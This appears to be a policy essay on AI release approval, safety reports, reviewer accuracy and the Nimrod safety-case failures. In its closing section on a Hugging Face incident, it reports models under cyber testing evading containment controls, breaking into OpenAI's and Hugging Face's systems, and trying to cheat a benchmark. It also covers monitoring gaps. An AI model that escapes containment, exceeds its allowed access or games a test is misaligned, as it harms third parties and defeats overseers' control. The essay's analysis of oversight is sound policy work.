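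Anthropic has drafted a bill under which developers would publish reports on new models and registered outside evaluators would review them regularly. The government could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale set in SB 53, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

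The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, combines disclosure with emergency powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Developers would publish information, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is stricter than any of the four designs. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

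Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. But the new majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so an approval rule looks unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind again.

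### How good would the reviewers have to be?

The main argument for requiring approval before release is that some harm is irreversible. Fining a developer afterwards does not recover a stolen model or undo an attack. The developer also profits from the release and has most of the evidence about its risks, so it makes sense for the developer to bear the burden of proof.

Supporters of disclosure can answer that nobody yet agrees on how to judge whether safeguards work, as GovAI found for biological misuse. Officials with the power to approve releases would therefore have to make up a standard case by case. Disclosure gives researchers the results they need to develop a standard first.

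The benefit of making release legally depend on the reports varies greatly with how well reviewers identify dangerous models. Suppose developers submit 100 models, two of which have a dangerous weakness. If reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly hold back 10% of the others, they would stop 1.6 dangerous models on average and hold back 9.8 sound ones, or about six sound models for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile if the dangerous release could kill thousands of people. If reviewers caught only 20% of the dangerous models and still wrongly held back 10% of the others, they would hold back about 25 sound models for each dangerous one they stopped, and most of the dangerous models would be released with official approval.

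Anderljung and colleagues suggest keeping the strictest rule for the most dangerous models. This makes sense because a dangerous weakness is more likely in those models and would do more harm. A short waiting period for such models would be a reasonable start while regulators build expertise. A 30-day wait from Astra's Critical rating would have held the model until 1 October, three days after AISI reported its supply-chain results.

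### Evidence, thresholds and honesty

A regulator that relies on the two reports is trusting the company that wants to release the model. Stricter rules make this worse in one way, because the company has more to lose from an unfavourable finding. The usual defence is that operators in other dangerous industries also write their own safety cases, since they know their equipment best, but that only helps if the regulator can check the work. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would address this well by having the Department of Energy run its own tests and letting it demand a model's code, training data and weights.

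Developers also choose their own capability thresholds. If a law blocked models that a developer rated "Critical", OpenAI could change what the law covered by editing its Preparedness Framework. Lehane acknowledges that frontier companies "largely set their own rules" for these risks.

Legislators can set a threshold themselves, but a good one is hard to find. The figure of 50 deaths or $1 billion in Anthropic's draft describes a disaster, so someone still has to decide which test results indicate that such a disaster is likely. Hawley and Blumenthal would set the threshold at 10^26 operations of computing power. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a model can do, and only Congress could approve a new definition. It would be more practical for a regulator to publish capability thresholds, revise them every year, and judge each model by the version in force when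 its review began.

Making release legally depend on the reports could also penalize honest developers. The EU's Henna Virkkunen takes the view that a company should not sell a system it calls very dangerous. If regulators adopted that view, the most candid developer would be the first barred from selling its product, and staff across the industry would learn to write "no conclusive evidence" instead of "dangerous".

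The regulator can remove much of this incentive by judging the risk that remains after safeguards, so that a developer can admit to a dangerous capability and still release the model. It should also treat a badly tested model as if it had the capability, because otherwise a developer could benefit from weak tests.

Penalties also have to be large enough to deter developers from hiding findings. Suppose an honest finding would delay a model by two months and cost the developer $200 million. A single $1 million fine would be too small. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an early version of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, one violation would cost as much as the delay after 200 days, but only if someone discovered it.

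### Rivals at home and abroad

Anthropic fears that less careful developers would pull ahead if it paused. This is a strong argument against one developer pausing on its own, but a weaker one against a law, since a law would delay every large developer that sells in the country.

Making release legally depend on the reports would not delay foreign developers that sell elsewhere, or remove models whose weights are already public. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the current frontier. How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. If the nearest foreign rival were six months behind, a 30-day wait would use up a sixth of the lead, while a seven-month approval queue would use up all of it. Attackers might then get the same help from a rival's model with worse safeguards.

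Smaller domestic companies have a different complaint. The Next Web argues that OpenAI is asking for requirements it already meets, so a large company could comply easily while a small one would have to build a department to do so. Lawmakers have partly addressed this by exempting smaller firms. The June draft covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's framework has a similar threshold, but also covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company just above the threshold would still find a long review harder to afford than OpenAI would.

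### The Nimrod safety case

A company can meet every reporting requirement and still fail to think about what could go wrong. The best-known example is the 2004–05 safety case that declared the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe, a danger the designers had created decades earlier.

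Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturer. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks were still open or badly handled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The writers had not addressed the lack of a fire suppression system in a part of the fuselage where fuel could reach hot pipes.

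According to a summary of the review reposted by Parallel Project Training, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, also deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. The customer and QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, both came away with a false sense of security. An AI regulator that receives only a finished report would be in much the same position. It should also ask for the developer's working list of unresolved problems, because the Nimrod's fatal risk would have shown up in such a list.

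Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They were written to show that the equipment was safe rather than to find reasons why it might not be, and auditors checked the procedure more than the substance. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns its inspectors about a related problem, a "good news culture" in which expert judgement usually supports the claim. Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 showed some of the same bias, because Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers were less reassuring.

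The review proposed to keep safety cases but change how people wrote them:

- The armed forces and their regulator would write and maintain each case themselves instead of outsourcing it to industry.
- Front-line crews and maintenance staff would have a major role.
- Each type of aircraft would have one short case, backed by a single register of risks.
- The name would change to "Risk Case", as a reminder that the purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety.

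The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator the government set up after the review. The proposed new name was one of the four recommendations it rejected.

Most of these remedies would suit AI reports. The people who run the tests and read the monitors' alerts should help write the reports, and each report could open with the most likely way the model might still cause a disaster. Writing the case in-house needs more care. The armed forces flew the Nimrod, so bringing the work in-house gave it to the organisation whose own people would die if the case was wrong. An AI developer builds and runs its own model and already writes its own reports, but many of the people at risk are outside the company, so the reports still need an independent critic.

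Despite the disaster, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when properly used, and he concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the writers had prepared its case with proper care (*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). But Sujan et al. (2016) point to studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool. The long use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation is therefore weaker support for an AI approval rule than it first appears.

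### The Hugging Face incident

No legal condition on release would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and that it had reduced their refusals for the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says the models were trying to cheat on the benchmark and used at least three previously unknown security flaws.

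OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a highly capable research model meant only for internal use. Under a rule that applies at release, OpenAI might never have had to file anything about the model.

Both reports would have had to cover the danger. In the capability report, staff would have had to warn that the model could find and combine unknown flaws without human help. Epoch AI argues that this level of ability was foreseeable from earlier benchmarks and expert assessments. The larger gap was in the safeguards against a misaligned model. A safeguards report for the test itself would have had to show that the isolation would hold and that monitors would catch an escape quickly. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. Refusals and customer bans, which take up much of an ordinary safeguards report, would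 have made no difference.

Staff need a provisional safeguards report before they know what a model can do. They need test results to write the capability report, but to get good results they have to switch off refusals and give the model tools, which makes the test dangerous. A cautious rule would be to assume that a new model is one level more capable than its predecessor. If the last model was High in cybersecurity, staff would contain the new one as if it were Critical until the tests showed otherwise.

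According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, outside security experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed models communicating in unexpected ways during tests in May and June but let training continue. If that is right, a review partway through training could have caught the problem weeks before the break-in.

Existing laws only partly cover this stage. The EU's position on unreleased models is unsettled. Huxiu notes that Illinois's new law covers development as well as deployment, but that its main disclosure duties begin only at deployment. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop internal work, but the commerce secretary would first have to learn of a danger that OpenAI had missed. Lehane's proposal to promptly notify companies when a model has broken into their systems would help them only after the break-in.

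OpenAI now voluntarily reviews its models before internal use as well as before release. Large developers start too many training runs and tests for a regulator to approve each one. The regulator could instead approve each developer's rules for containing dangerous tests, then send inspectors without notice to check whether staff follow them.
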